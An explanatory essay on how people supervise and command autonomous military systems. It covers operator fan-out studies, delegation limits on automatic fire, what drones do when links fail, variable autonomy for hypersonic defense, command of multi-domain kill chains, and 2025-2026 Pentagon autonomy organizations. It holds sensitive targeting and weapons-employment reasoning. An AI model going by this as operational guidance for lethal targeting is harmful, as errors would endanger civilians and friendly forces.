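If a robot can be left alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and each interaction takes 20, the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. After attending to one robot, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time to attend to six others. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses activity time instead of neglect time. If activity time runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, it is 140 seconds here, and 140/20 is also 7.

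Seven robots is an upper bound because it assumes that the operator works during all 140 seconds and notices each problem immediately, and that no two robots need help at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five robots would already keep this operator busy about 71 percent of the time.

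Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Waiting time includes time a robot spends queued behind other robots and time it spends in trouble before the operator notices. If the robots in the example wait 20 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from seven to four.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defenses, in one easier and one harder 30-minute session. Problems the operator had not noticed caused 63 percent of the delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the delays lowered the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which of four kinds of software support the operator had. A cut of that size would reduce a fan-out of seven to between two and four.

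The most automated version armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Putting the human on the loop in this way should have removed most of the queue, but predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent because operators overlooked other problems. Operators also struggled with a version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a veto takes none of the operator's attention.

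The formula also leaves out the operator's effect on neglect time, which it treats as a property of the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on how many robots one operator can handle, and the number achieved falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate gets less accurate. An operator who trusts the robot too little wastes time on needless checks, and one who trusts it too much returns to it too late. In the paper's test, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots an operator could handle.

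Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found that the largest useful team is always at least as big as the fan-out, which makes the fan-out a lower bound, not an upper one. She reasoned that the formula uses averages, while real tasks vary in length and timing. When tasks vary, an operator sometimes has nothing to do, and an extra robot can use that time, as long as robots may wait at other moments. Her finding probably conflicts less with Cummings and Mitchell's than it seems to, because she wanted to get more work out of a team, while they wanted to keep every vehicle above a minimum standard. Her number may be better for robots that survey a field. For armed aircraft, a planner should use the lower number, because an aircraft waiting for help may be flying into enemy fire.

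Even an operator with a low average workload may not be free when a robot needs attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates from single-robot trials that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for only 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. But it cautions that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait. It proposes queuing the alerts and pausing each robot until the operator is free. This works only for robots that can stop safely, which excludes most robots in flight.

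A more recent drone study, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), shows what an operator loses near the calculated limit. It used the fan-out formula to estimate that one pilot could supervise about 10.6 drones inspecting buildings. Six experienced pilots then supervised five, ten and 15 simulated drones through a mixed-reality headset. At intervals, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

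| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status and safety (1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (1 is perfect) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

At ten drones, close to the number the formula gave, each drone was almost as productive as before, but the pilots knew much less about which drones were in trouble and why. Total output was highest with 15, so a manager who looked only at inspection points would have chosen the largest fleet. One pilot said that five would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and he would handle 15 only in a simulator.

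The size of the fleet also changed how the pilots worked. With five drones they intervened more and adjusted the plan, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alarms. Nobody had told them to switch from active control to supervision by exception. A planner who adds robots without adding operators may therefore change the control mode in practice while the written plan stays the same. The study had only six pilots and no weapons, so it is better evidence for this general pattern than for any particular number.

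An operator who doesn't have to deal with robots individually can supervise far more than ten. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They took part in a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose last field exercise was at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A single commander directed a swarm of small ground vehicles and drones through a mock town by assigning tactics, such as watching a building, to groups, and software could choose the individual robots. The commander's estimated workload crossed the overload threshold in 3.2 percent of 12,181 readings.

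This is consistent with the fan-out formula, because one interaction covered many robots. If a group of 15 needs no more attention than a single robot, an operator with a fan-out of seven can direct 105 robots while making only seven decisions. The exercise also left out the hardest part of target review, which is telling enemies from civilians. Printed tags represented both, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table. The trial is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots around a town, but it did not test whether that person could also check that many targets.

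### Delegation limits

When people cannot check every target, a commander can still limit what the system may attack before activating it. These delegation limits cover target types, area, duration and stopping conditions. In the missile example, the captain might allow automatic fire for 20 minutes, only at objects approaching faster than 500 meters per second within one 60-degree sector extending 30 kilometers. The captain might also require the system to stop after four shots, or as soon as the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft fails.

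Each limit prevents particular mistakes but also restricts the defense. The minimum target speed protects airliners, which cruise at about 250 meters per second, but it also stops the system from firing at slow attack drones, so the crew needs another way to deal with those. The sector limit can keep the gun from firing along a friendly flight route, but then the gun can't respond if the enemy attacks along that route. After four shots, a person has to check again before the system can continue firing, even though a fifth missile may already be on its way.

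The length of a weapon's search matters because the planner's information goes out of date. Suppose a planner has confirmed that a valley contains no civilian vehicles and sends in a weapon to search for tanks. If the nearest road traffic was 10 kilometers away at launch, a bus moving at 15 meters per second could reach the valley in about 11 minutes. A smaller search area or a shorter time limit would make it more likely that the planner's information is still true when the weapon attacks.

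Limits can be set with more care than a review during the attack, because a captain can spend an hour on them beforehand with a chart and a lawyer, rather than 20 seconds. But the captain has to foresee what will happen. Scherrenburg describes systems that act automatically once every component shows a green light, and warns of circumstances that fall outside their preset parameters. The friendly fighter with the broken transponder is such a case, because it satisfies every condition for attack if it returns through the permitted sector at twice the speed of sound.

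The US Department of Defense set similar limits in its original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. It permitted human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks, but not to select people as targets. This combination makes sense because such attacks present many targets and leave little time to respond, while the small defended area and the exclusion of people reduce the likely harm from a wrong shot.

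### What should a system do when its link fails?

A planner also has to choose what a remote system does when it loses contact with its operator. The basic choices are to hold, return or continue. Losing contact is fairly common. The robots at Fort Campbell used a mobile network that required a line of sight to the base station, and Adams and colleagues report that vehicles periodically lost contact even without enemy jamming. Human Rights Watch noted that the 2023 directive still lists communications degradation as a possible cause of failure.

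A system that holds when it loses contact waits in place. This gives the operator a chance to reconnect, but an aircraft burns fuel while it circles, and a ground vehicle may block a road or be captured. Returning is more likely to save the machine, but it abandons the mission. If an enemy learns that a drone flies home whenever it loses contact, they can get rid of it by jamming its link instead of shooting it down. Continuing the mission prevents this, but nobody can then cancel the attack, even if the target has moved next to a school.

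The planner can make this choice separately for movement and for weapons. An armed vehicle might keep driving to its destination but stop selecting targets. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive took this approach for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It required a design that, if communications were degraded or lost, would attack only targets an authorized operator had already selected. The requirement did not specify whether the platform should hold, return or continue, and it allowed the weapon to finish an attack on a target chosen earlier. A time limit on the operator's selection would make this safer, for the same reason as in the valley.

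The planner must also decide how long a communications gap can last before the drone treats the link as lost. A drone that turns back after every two-second gap is unlikely to complete its mission, but a ten-minute wait leaves it unsupervised for all that time. For a weapon with a human on the loop, the waiting period is the longest time the commander will accept with no human able to intervene.

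Holding can also overload the operator. In the *FleetScape* simulation, a drone that lost its satellite positioning usually stopped and waited for the pilot, and Xu and colleagues estimated that fixing the problem took about 38 seconds. If jamming stopped ten drones at once, the last would wait nearly six minutes for its turn. The fan-out formula does not account for this because it assumes that robots get into trouble separately. A fleet that one person can supervise in peacetime may therefore need several people, or a different fallback, in a war.

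### Variable autonomy and hypersonic weapons

If the best control mode depends on all these inputs, it may have to change during an operation. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) apply this idea to hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Their essay, written for a conference of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany, is a proposal and not NATO doctrine. Both work for Monterey Technologies, an American contractor.

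They ask three questions:

- Does a human on the loop deliver quick and relevant responses better than a human in the loop?
- Can forces adapt their present in-the-loop command systems to much shorter decision times by using variable autonomy?
- Do forces dare to use weapons with a human out of the loop, when brittle automation could cause cascading failures?

Cowen and Williams say none of these questions has a clear answer yet. They also define "in the loop" and "on the loop" unusually. A human in the loop has complete control to start or stop the automation, while a human on the loop controls only its planning. A sailor who can stop an automatic gun would usually be called on the loop, but under their definitions the sailor is in the loop. A reader who misses this will think Cowen and Williams demand more human approval than they do.

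The time budget partly answers their first question. Under the usual definitions, having a human on the loop produces a quicker response to targets nobody has checked. Whether the response is also relevant depends on how many of those targets are hostile.

Cowen and Williams propose variable autonomy as a way to adapt in-the-loop systems. They don't define the term exactly, but the general idea is that the machine's share of the work changes with conditions. They want people to keep control during testing, training and early use, and they suggest a cautious period with a human on the loop before any move beyond that. They also prefer "management by consent", in which the machine needs the operator's agreement, to "management by exception", in which the operator only steps in to object, because requiring consent keeps the operator mentally engaged.

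Cowen and Williams warn that what they call brittle automation, which works normally up to some limit and then fails suddenly, can lead to cascading failure. In their example, an uncrewed boat has to hold its position to launch a weapon. If seaweed fouls the propeller, the software may add engine power to compensate, and everything looks normal to the operator until the engine reaches its limit. Cowen and Williams would have the boat report early that it is compensating, and reduce its own automation as conditions get worse. This approach, which they call graceful degradation, gives the operator time to act before the failure spreads to other systems.

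In a hypothetical weapon system cascade, a radar mistakes debris for a missile and shares the false track with five ships. Each ship fires automatically, the interceptions create more debris, and the radar reports that debris as more missiles. By the time an officer understands the problem, the ships may have few interceptors left for a real attack. Having a person review each target could break this chain. A limit of four shots per ship could also keep the error from growing while someone looked for it.

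Cowen and Williams would require consent except when the available time is close to zero. This exception weakens their proposal because hypersonic weapons create that situation. In the illustrative time budget, a missile at five times the speed of sound left no time for people. Their approach would keep people more involved in slower phases, such as planning and monitoring, but it would not give them time to make a decision in the last few seconds. They also reported no test results. They proposed a research program in which experts would compare computer-generated strike plans, which might improve mission planning but would not show whether an operator can take back control during a missile attack.

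Changing modes also takes time. An operator who suddenly gets control back must first work out what is happening, and Cummings and Mitchell could not separate that delay from the rest of the interaction in their experiment. If the delay took 12 seconds in the ship example, the remaining eight would leave time for only one target review. Variable autonomy is therefore more practical when a warning lets the crew change modes before an attack. The captain might order automatic fire within set limits when intelligence indicates that enemy launchers are moving, and return to individual approval when an airliner enters the area or the warning expires.

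## Who commands when machines from several domains fight together?

When machines from several services attack a target together, each unit has its own commander, and a joint headquarters coordinates the units. Usually, no single person controls every step.

In a hypothetical example, an Air Force drone finds what looks like a truck-mounted missile launcher. Software combines the drone's video with a satellite image, and a program proposes an Army rocket battery to strike the launcher. The battery fires while a cyber unit blinds the radar that protects the launcher. The table applies the loop phrases, which normally describe attacks, to every step.

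| Step | The machine's part | The person's position | Owner of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The drone spots a possible launcher | On the loop: the crew watches and can redirect the drone | Air Force squadron |
| Second look | Satellite software finds the same truck in an image | Out of the loop | Space unit |
| Fusion | Software merges both reports into one track | Out of the loop | Joint headquarters |
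| Pairing | A program ranks the units that could strike | In the loop: a targeting officer chooses one | Joint headquarters |
| Blinding the radar | Code disrupts the radar | In the loop: a cyber commander approves | Cyber unit |
| Firing | A computer prepares the rockets | In the loop: the battery commander approves | Army battery |
| Flight | The rockets steer to the coordinates | Out of the loop | Nobody after launch |
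| Assessment | The drone compares images from before and after | On the loop: an analyst can correct the result | Air Force squadron |

Three officers each approve something in this operation, but none of them approves the identification of the truck as a launcher. The drone's crew could have objected, but only if they noticed a mistake. Each officer may assume that somebody else checked. To prevent this, a planner can make one named person responsible for the identification and give the battery commander the name of whoever confirmed it and the time they did so.

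Adding approvals does not necessarily help. Suppose each of the three officers would catch four out of five wrong targets. If they worked from separate evidence, only one wrong target in 125 would get past all of them. But if they all relied on the same fused track and it led them to the same mistakes, one in five would get through, as with a single officer.

The separate decisions also take time. Suppose the launcher will drive away after ten minutes. Confirming the target takes one minute, choosing the battery three, approving the cyber attack five, and approving the launch two. The rockets then fly for three minutes. If these steps happen one after another, the rockets land after 14 minutes. If the cyber unit and the battery seek approval at the same time, and the battery waits for both answers, the rockets land after 12 minutes, which is still too late.

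The battery could instead fire after six minutes, without waiting for the cyber decision. The rockets would then land at nine minutes, when that decision is due. If the cyber commander refuses, the rockets fly into working air defenses. Either commander can therefore ruin the other's plan without exceeding their own authority. The cyber commander could avoid this by approving the cyberattack in advance, for one named radar and a fixed period.

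A single label such as "semi-autonomous" would hide all these differences. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends specifying which functions of a system are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. For an operation across domains, a planner should also specify who is responsible for each function.

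### The network between sensors and shooters

The US effort to connect these steps is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Combined" refers to allies and "joint" to the different services. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on the early Pentagon AI program Project Maven, describes CJADC2 in *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* as largely an extension of ideas that Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, presented to NATO in 2016.

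Work's model was the Battle of Britain in 1940. The British had a grid of sensors that found German bombers, a grid of communications and control rooms for deciding where to meet them, and a grid of fighters that attacked. CJADC2 is meant to do the same with satellites, drones, ships, guns and cyber units. Its planners want shooters to respond faster when sensors detect a target, and want to let units act with less central direction.

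The services are building their own parts of the network, including the Army's Project Convergence and the Navy's Project Overmatch. In September 2025 the Marine Corps established Project Dynamis, in partnership with Overmatch, to modernize its contribution (Marine Corps, 2025). One aim is for Marines near the enemy to pass on "weapons quality data", meaning data accurate enough to aim with. A drone report that is off by 200 meters may help the battery search for a truck, but it isn't accurate enough to hit one.

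CSIS distinguishes the AI on an individual drone from the orchestration software above it. The AI on the drone recognizes targets and helps with navigation, and is already used routinely in Ukraine. The orchestration software combines intelligence, assigns tasks, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and tracks whose drone is where. CSIS expects it eventually to make decisions across the whole kill chain.

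The Pentagon wants AI tools for this layer. In April 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) ordered the Army to enable AI-driven command and to field unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026. The administration now calls the department the Department of War, and its *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including AI-powered swarms and battle management agents. According to Breaking Defense, the Agent Network project is supposed to produce semi-autonomous software agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to executing a kill chain. In the example, such an agent might do both the fusion and the pairing.

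The Department of War (2026) required first demonstrations by users within six months of its January 2026 memo, and monthly demonstrations of progress to the deputy secretary. A successful demonstration would show that the software can work, but not that it works across services while an enemy is jamming the links. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new official to establish and enforce common interfaces for unmanned systems, which suggests that many of them could not yet connect reliably. CJADC2 in late 2026 is better understood as a set of programs with deadlines than as a finished network.

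### Who has authority when units change roles?

Military staffs often link units through support relationships. The supported commander sets the priorities, and the supporting commander usually decides how to help. In the example, the drone supports the battery while the rockets are in flight. A few minutes later the battery might support the drone by firing at an air defense gun that threatens it.

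These command relationships may change much more often in future. Shanahan's paper includes an optimistic scenario for 2035 in which US forces have adopted Mosaic warfare, a concept that combines human command with AI-enabled machine control. Commanders there break up groups of units and machines and quickly form new ones. This would make the force flexible, but someone would have to decide who may give orders to the machines in each new group.

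A drone that receives conflicting orders follows whichever one its software accepts as authorized, without asking for clarification as a pilot could. Suppose the Air Force squadron lends the drone to the battery and then, while the rockets are in flight, orders it away to protect a tanker aircraft. If the drone follows the latest order, the rockets may lose the tracking they depend on. If it follows the highest-ranking officer, a general's outdated order can override one from a captain who knows more about the situation. If it always follows the squadron, the loan gives the battery little control over it.

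None of these rules works in every case, so the loan should have an end time and a named officer who settles conflicts. Both units also need to confirm the loan, much as one pilot tells the other when taking the controls. Without confirmation, a lost message could leave the squadron believing it has handed over the drone while the battery believes it hasn't received it. The drone would then have no active controller, even though both units were following their procedures.

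President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI adds a legal reason to track these changes in control. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), he ordered agencies to keep fielded systems controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. If a drone changes hands three times in an hour, an investigator would need a record of who had authority at each minute, because the normal command chart would not show this.

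### Whose rules apply?

All the US services follow the same directive on autonomous weapons, but their units may have different rules of engagement and different people who can approve an attack. A battery commander may have authority to fire at a launcher but none over the cyber attack that makes the shot possible.

Working with allies adds treaty obligations and national restrictions. Suppose an allied drone finds the launcher, and the ally belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States has not joined. The ally's officers may need to know which rockets the American battery will use before they share the target's position. A pairing program based only on range and speed would not account for this.

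One solution is to apply the strictest rule to the whole operation, which is simple but may stop a legal American attack because of an ally's minor contribution. Another is to assign each task only to a country that permits it. This preserves more options, but the program needs a machine-readable list of every country's restrictions. Governments can change these overnight, so someone on each country's staff would have to keep the list up to date.

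The same issue affects information sharing. In Shanahan's optimistic scenario, people set the permissions for sharing data, and generative AI applies them in nearly real time. This would be much faster than having an officer review every image. But the software would then control what allied commanders see, and they are unlikely to object to a missing warning they don't know about. In his pessimistic scenario, incompatible encryption and proprietary components prevent sharing, with disastrous results in a war with China.

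### How does a commander see what machines have agreed?

Machines that work together may divide tasks without human approval. Two drones might swap search areas because one is low on fuel. An Air Force drone and the firing computer of an Army rocket battery might coordinate a 40-second delay in firing so that the drone can get a better view. The officer at headquarters may see only that the battery hasn't fired and assume that its crew is hesitating. If the officer then orders another battery to attack, both batteries may fire at the same truck.

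To prevent this mistake, the commander needs to see not only where each machine is but also its current task, the reason for any recent change, and when the arrangement ends. Nobody could read all of that for hundreds of machines, so the display would have to show mainly the agreements that affect a target, a limit or another unit. Whoever writes the rule for what counts as important also influences what the commander knows.

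Commanders can also restrict the agreements. They might let machines exchange search areas freely but require approval before the machines exchange targets. They should set delegation limits for the group as a whole. If ten drones may each fire twice, the group can fire 20 times without any drone exceeding its own limit. A commander who wanted no more than four shots in the valley would have to set a shared limit of four and decide what each drone does when it can't find out how many shots the others have fired.

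Different AI tools may also contradict each other. Shanahan's pessimistic scenario includes models trained on different data that give contradictory guidance to headquarters and to troops in the field. In the example, a headquarters program might classify the truck as a launcher while the battery's program classifies it as a fuel truck. The safest default is to hold fire until a person has compared the evidence, but a launcher that leaves in ten minutes may escape in the meantime. Commanders should therefore decide in advance who resolves such contradictions.

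### What happens when friendly and hostile machines meet?

A commander can inspect and change the rules that friendly machines follow, but usually does not know the enemy's. Two sets of rules that are reasonable separately may be dangerous when they interact.

Suppose friendly software sends one drone to identify each hostile aircraft that appears, and hostile software sends two more aircraft for every drone that approaches. The first hostile aircraft attracts one drone, which attracts two more hostile aircraft, which attract two more drones, and so on. If both sides have enough aircraft, each has 63 in the area after five rounds of reinforcements, even though neither commander decided to start a confrontation and no machine malfunctioned.

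A limit on one side is enough to stop this growth. If the friendly software needs a person's approval to send more than four drones, the hostile software soon has nothing new to react to. But the friendly commander then has to accept that some hostile aircraft will remain unidentified.

In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) use "flash war" to mean a conflict that develops too quickly for people to manage in the usual way. They suggest that senior leaders might respond by centralizing decisions, because they would have so little time and their forces would be so dispersed.

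Lack of time is a weak reason to centralize decisions during a fight. A general at a distant headquarters cannot answer in two seconds any better than a captain can, and the communications link adds delay. But senior leaders can make some decisions, such as the four-drone limit, before the fight begins, so centralization is more plausible for those than for decisions about individual targets.

Exercises can reveal some harmful interactions between friendly machines. They are less reliable for revealing interactions with enemy machines because the force has to guess how the enemy's software behaves. Swarm Forge, another of the Pentagon's AI projects, is meant to develop ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled forces, so it could help improve those guesses.

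### Does automation pull decisions up or push them down?

Beyond their point about flash wars, Simonetti and Tripodi mainly argue that automation may concentrate decisions at the political or strategic level, which would bypass experienced staffs and weaken mission command.

Simonetti and Tripodi reason from Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They argue that machines will observe, orient and act faster, but that deciding will still need human judgment. Modern networks also let leaders watch a battle from far away, and leaders want certainty. A senior leader who can see everything a junior officer sees may be tempted to make the junior officer's decisions. Simonetti and Tripodi compare the change to a coach who becomes a chess player and moves the pieces directly.

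Simonetti and Tripodi also worry that a leader with an AI system that seems to know everything might treat it as an oracle and stop listening to the staff. They think such a leader, facing fewer casualties among friendly troops, might find a preventive war more attractive.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the whole chain of command followed the 1st Marine Division's advance from a distance. The German 7th Panzer Division had much more freedom in France in 1940, when headquarters had no technology to watch it in such detail. In Afghanistan, the theater commander often had to approve targets even when a squad or platoon carried out the operation.

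The Iraq example shows that senior officers watched, but not that they took over the decisions. Simonetti and Tripodi write that the division commander's autonomy was up to the headquarters above. Afghanistan is better evidence because approval did move up the chain of command. But that war was a counterinsurgency, in which a single wrong target could do great political damage, and the enemy could not seriously disrupt American communications. Neither case involved autonomous weapons, so they show more about what leaders may do with a good network than about automation.

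Many supporters of CJADC2 expect the opposite. In Shanahan's optimistic scenario, even the smallest teams have an excellent picture of the battle around them, and commanders delegate more than in any earlier war. In his pessimistic scenario, officials in Washington use the same kind of shared picture to interfere in operations, tactical units become too confident that they understand the whole campaign, and command sometimes becomes paralyzed. Both scenarios are fiction, so they cannot settle the argument, but they illustrate how the same shared picture could support either outcome, depending on whether senior leaders restrain themselves.

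CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for smaller staffs supported by AI, partly because China plans to attack American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range weapons, and a large central staff is vulnerable. Smaller staffs might survive better, but decisions wouldn't necessarily move to junior officers. A general with five assistants and good software may be able to make decisions that once needed a subordinate headquarters, which is close to what Simonetti and Tripodi fear.

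Simonetti and Tripodi concede that autonomous systems will have delegated control of tactical actions when information is degraded. A distant general cannot micromanage a drone if the link to it fails. Simonetti and Tripodi's prediction is therefore strongest in small wars with reliable communications and weakest in a war against an opponent who can jam communications, which is the kind of war multi-domain operations are designed for.

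Some decisions will probably move up the chain of command and others down. A theater commander may set the target types, area and duration in the morning, while machines and the units near them choose the details in the afternoon. In the launcher example, the targeting officer at the joint headquarters would lose the most authority, because superiors set the limits and the software does the pairing. This fits Simonetti and Tripodi's warning that technology may bypass the operational level, between strategy and tactics, better than their larger claim that decisions will be concentrated at the top.

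The Pentagon's orders show that an organization can delegate experiments while centralizing standards, although they concern equipment rather than targets. In the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), Hegseth allowed colonels and officers of equal rank to test small, non-lethal autonomous drones in controlled environments. A year later, he gave one official authority over most unmanned programs.

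### The portfolio manager for unmanned systems

That official is the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. Hegseth created the post on June 29, 2026, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager reports to the deputy secretary and has authority over small and medium drones, ground robots, most uncrewed boats, swarming software and defenses against unmanned systems. The manager can direct budgets, set safety standards, decide when a system is ready for mass production and, where the law allows, stop its fielding.

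The manager can help with the connections in the launcher example by requiring machines to use common interfaces and data formats. A drone could then pass its track to another service's battery without special software. But Hegseth also wrote that the manager's authority to direct other organizations "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". The manager therefore cannot decide who may order an attack on the target.

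The portfolio also excludes several important machines. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) lists collaborative combat aircraft and the Navy's medium uncrewed surface vessel among the exceptions. For excluded systems, the manager must coordinate with other offices on data, communications and interfaces. If a collaborative combat aircraft found the launcher, the aircraft's connection to the battery would depend partly on that coordination. When Hegseth created the post, it was unclear what would happen to the services' existing autonomy offices.

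### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's other answer is a new military command. In April 2026 he told Congress that the Pentagon would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. A sub-unified command is part of a larger one. By September 30 the plan had grown, and Hegseth had announced a command with a four-star officer and "service-like authorities", according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. These authorities would give the command some of the control over people, money and buying equipment that the services normally have.

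To prepare for it, he started Project Agincourt under Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the project as a test of a faster way to buy equipment, in which operators work directly with engineers and companies. Exercises and, where possible, combat would show which systems should be expanded quickly.

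The services have also started to reorganize. The Army's acting secretary responded the next day with orders to establish an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and create autonomous units in branches including armor, aviation and artillery, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

On November 30, West and Strasiser sent senior leaders a one-page memo with deadlines for the joint command. Vincent (2026) reported its contents on December 2 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

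| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the proposed acquisition and service-like authorities |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate the commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

In the memo, West and Strasiser described an approved mission to bring the joint force and industry together to build and sustain affordable unmanned capabilities quickly, deliver lasting combat power and win the "cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission is mostly about supplying and adapting machines, and it does not settle who commands them when several services attack one target.

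Sources disagree about whether Congress must authorize the new combatant command. Vincent writes that it must. According to the National Law Review, the president can establish the command under existing law and must then notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The second reading seems more likely, because President Trump re-established US Space Command in 2019 and West and Strasiser planned for a lack of legislation, writing that the defense secretary could then delegate the authorities already available. The command could therefore exist by October 2027 with much less power over money than Hegseth proposed.

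The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill includes a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with a budget line and authority over operational tests. But Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for the new command in the final bill was uncertain.

Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* think another headquarters would duplicate existing work. Jennifer Kavanagh of the research group Defense Priorities says it would duplicate leadership too, and Justin Logan of the Cato Institute points out that Hegseth wants fewer four-star generals. These objections are reasonable if the command only buys drones, since the portfolio manager already oversees those purchases. They are weaker if it also trains units from different services to work together,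 because a drone crew and a battery with common equipment still have to learn how to hand over control.

The leadership is also complicated, since West and Strasiser report to Hegseth on Project Agincourt while the portfolio manager reports to the deputy secretary. In October, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, which relays reporting by Air & Space Forces Magazine, listed the command's structure, its leader and its relationship with the services' programs as open questions. The November memo set a date for choosing the leader but did not resolve the other two.

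It is also undecided whether the command would direct operations or mainly prepare forces for others to use. US Special Operations Command, a possible model, trains and equips units whose missions regional commanders normally direct. Under that arrangement, the new command might supply the drone in the launcher example and teach its crew how to transfer control, while the regional commander decided whom the drone supported. If the new command also kept authority over the drone during the mission, the battery might have to wait for its approval as well.

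## Can a commander give intent to a machine?

Under mission command, a human subordinate can work from a stated purpose, but a drone's software can do so only after somebody has turned that purpose into something it can calculate, such as goals, limits and a rule for choosing between conflicting goals. This works well enough for many tasks, but it becomes dangerous when circumstances change and the calculation no longer serves the purpose.

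### What people rely on

Between people, mission command depends on shared understanding, trust, initiative and answerability.

Shared understanding lets a subordinate recognize when an order no longer makes sense. A company might be ordered to hold a bridge until dark so that a supply column can cross. If the column takes another road, the company commander knows that the bridge no longer matters and asks for new orders. A robot programmed to "hold the bridge until dark" keeps holding it. A programmer could add a condition about the column, but nobody can list every way a purpose may lapse.

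Trust between a commander and a human subordinate is mutual. The commander believes that the subordinate is competent, and the subordinate believes that the commander will stand by a reasonable decision that turns out badly. A machine doesn't need that reassurance, so only the commander's belief in its competence remains. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) calls this belief confidence. It also warns that soldiers may misread a machine's behavior. In its example, a self-driving supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to familiar data, and the soldiers start to treat it like a working dog that has chosen a favorite.

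Confidence in these machines also varies from person to person. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at two US war colleges, and he described the results for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. Each officer read nine randomly varied scenarios about a war fought with new AI-enabled technology and rated their trust in it. They trusted the technology more when it was precise, supervised and used for non-lethal tasks, and much less when it carried out lethal strikes autonomously. A month later, nearly 500 officer cadets gave higher ratings and accepted less accurate machines. Neither group represents the US military as a whole, and people may behave differently in combat than in a survey. But the gap suggests that officers of different ranks might give the same robot different amounts of freedom.

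A machine can show some disciplined initiative, for example by finding a new route when a road is blocked. But it cannot decide that the journey has become pointless unless its specification covers that possibility.

Accountability is the hardest thing to transfer to a machine. A human subordinate can explain a decision, refuse an unlawful order and face punishment. A robot's log can help an investigator, but someone else has to answer for the actions it records.

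Robert Bunker rated armed robots against the US Army's principles of mission command in 2020, and Hepworth and colleagues revised his ratings.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense of confidence that it functions |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
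| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Four ratings went up in six years. Hepworth and colleagues cite recent advances in AI, but they base the new ratings mainly on a fictional story they wrote, so the ratings describe what the story's robot could do if it worked as imagined. They also concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and have not defined it for the machine, so the "yes" for shared understanding is premature. The six principles do not include answerability, although the Australian doctrine quoted in the paper lists responsibility and accountability among the elements of command.

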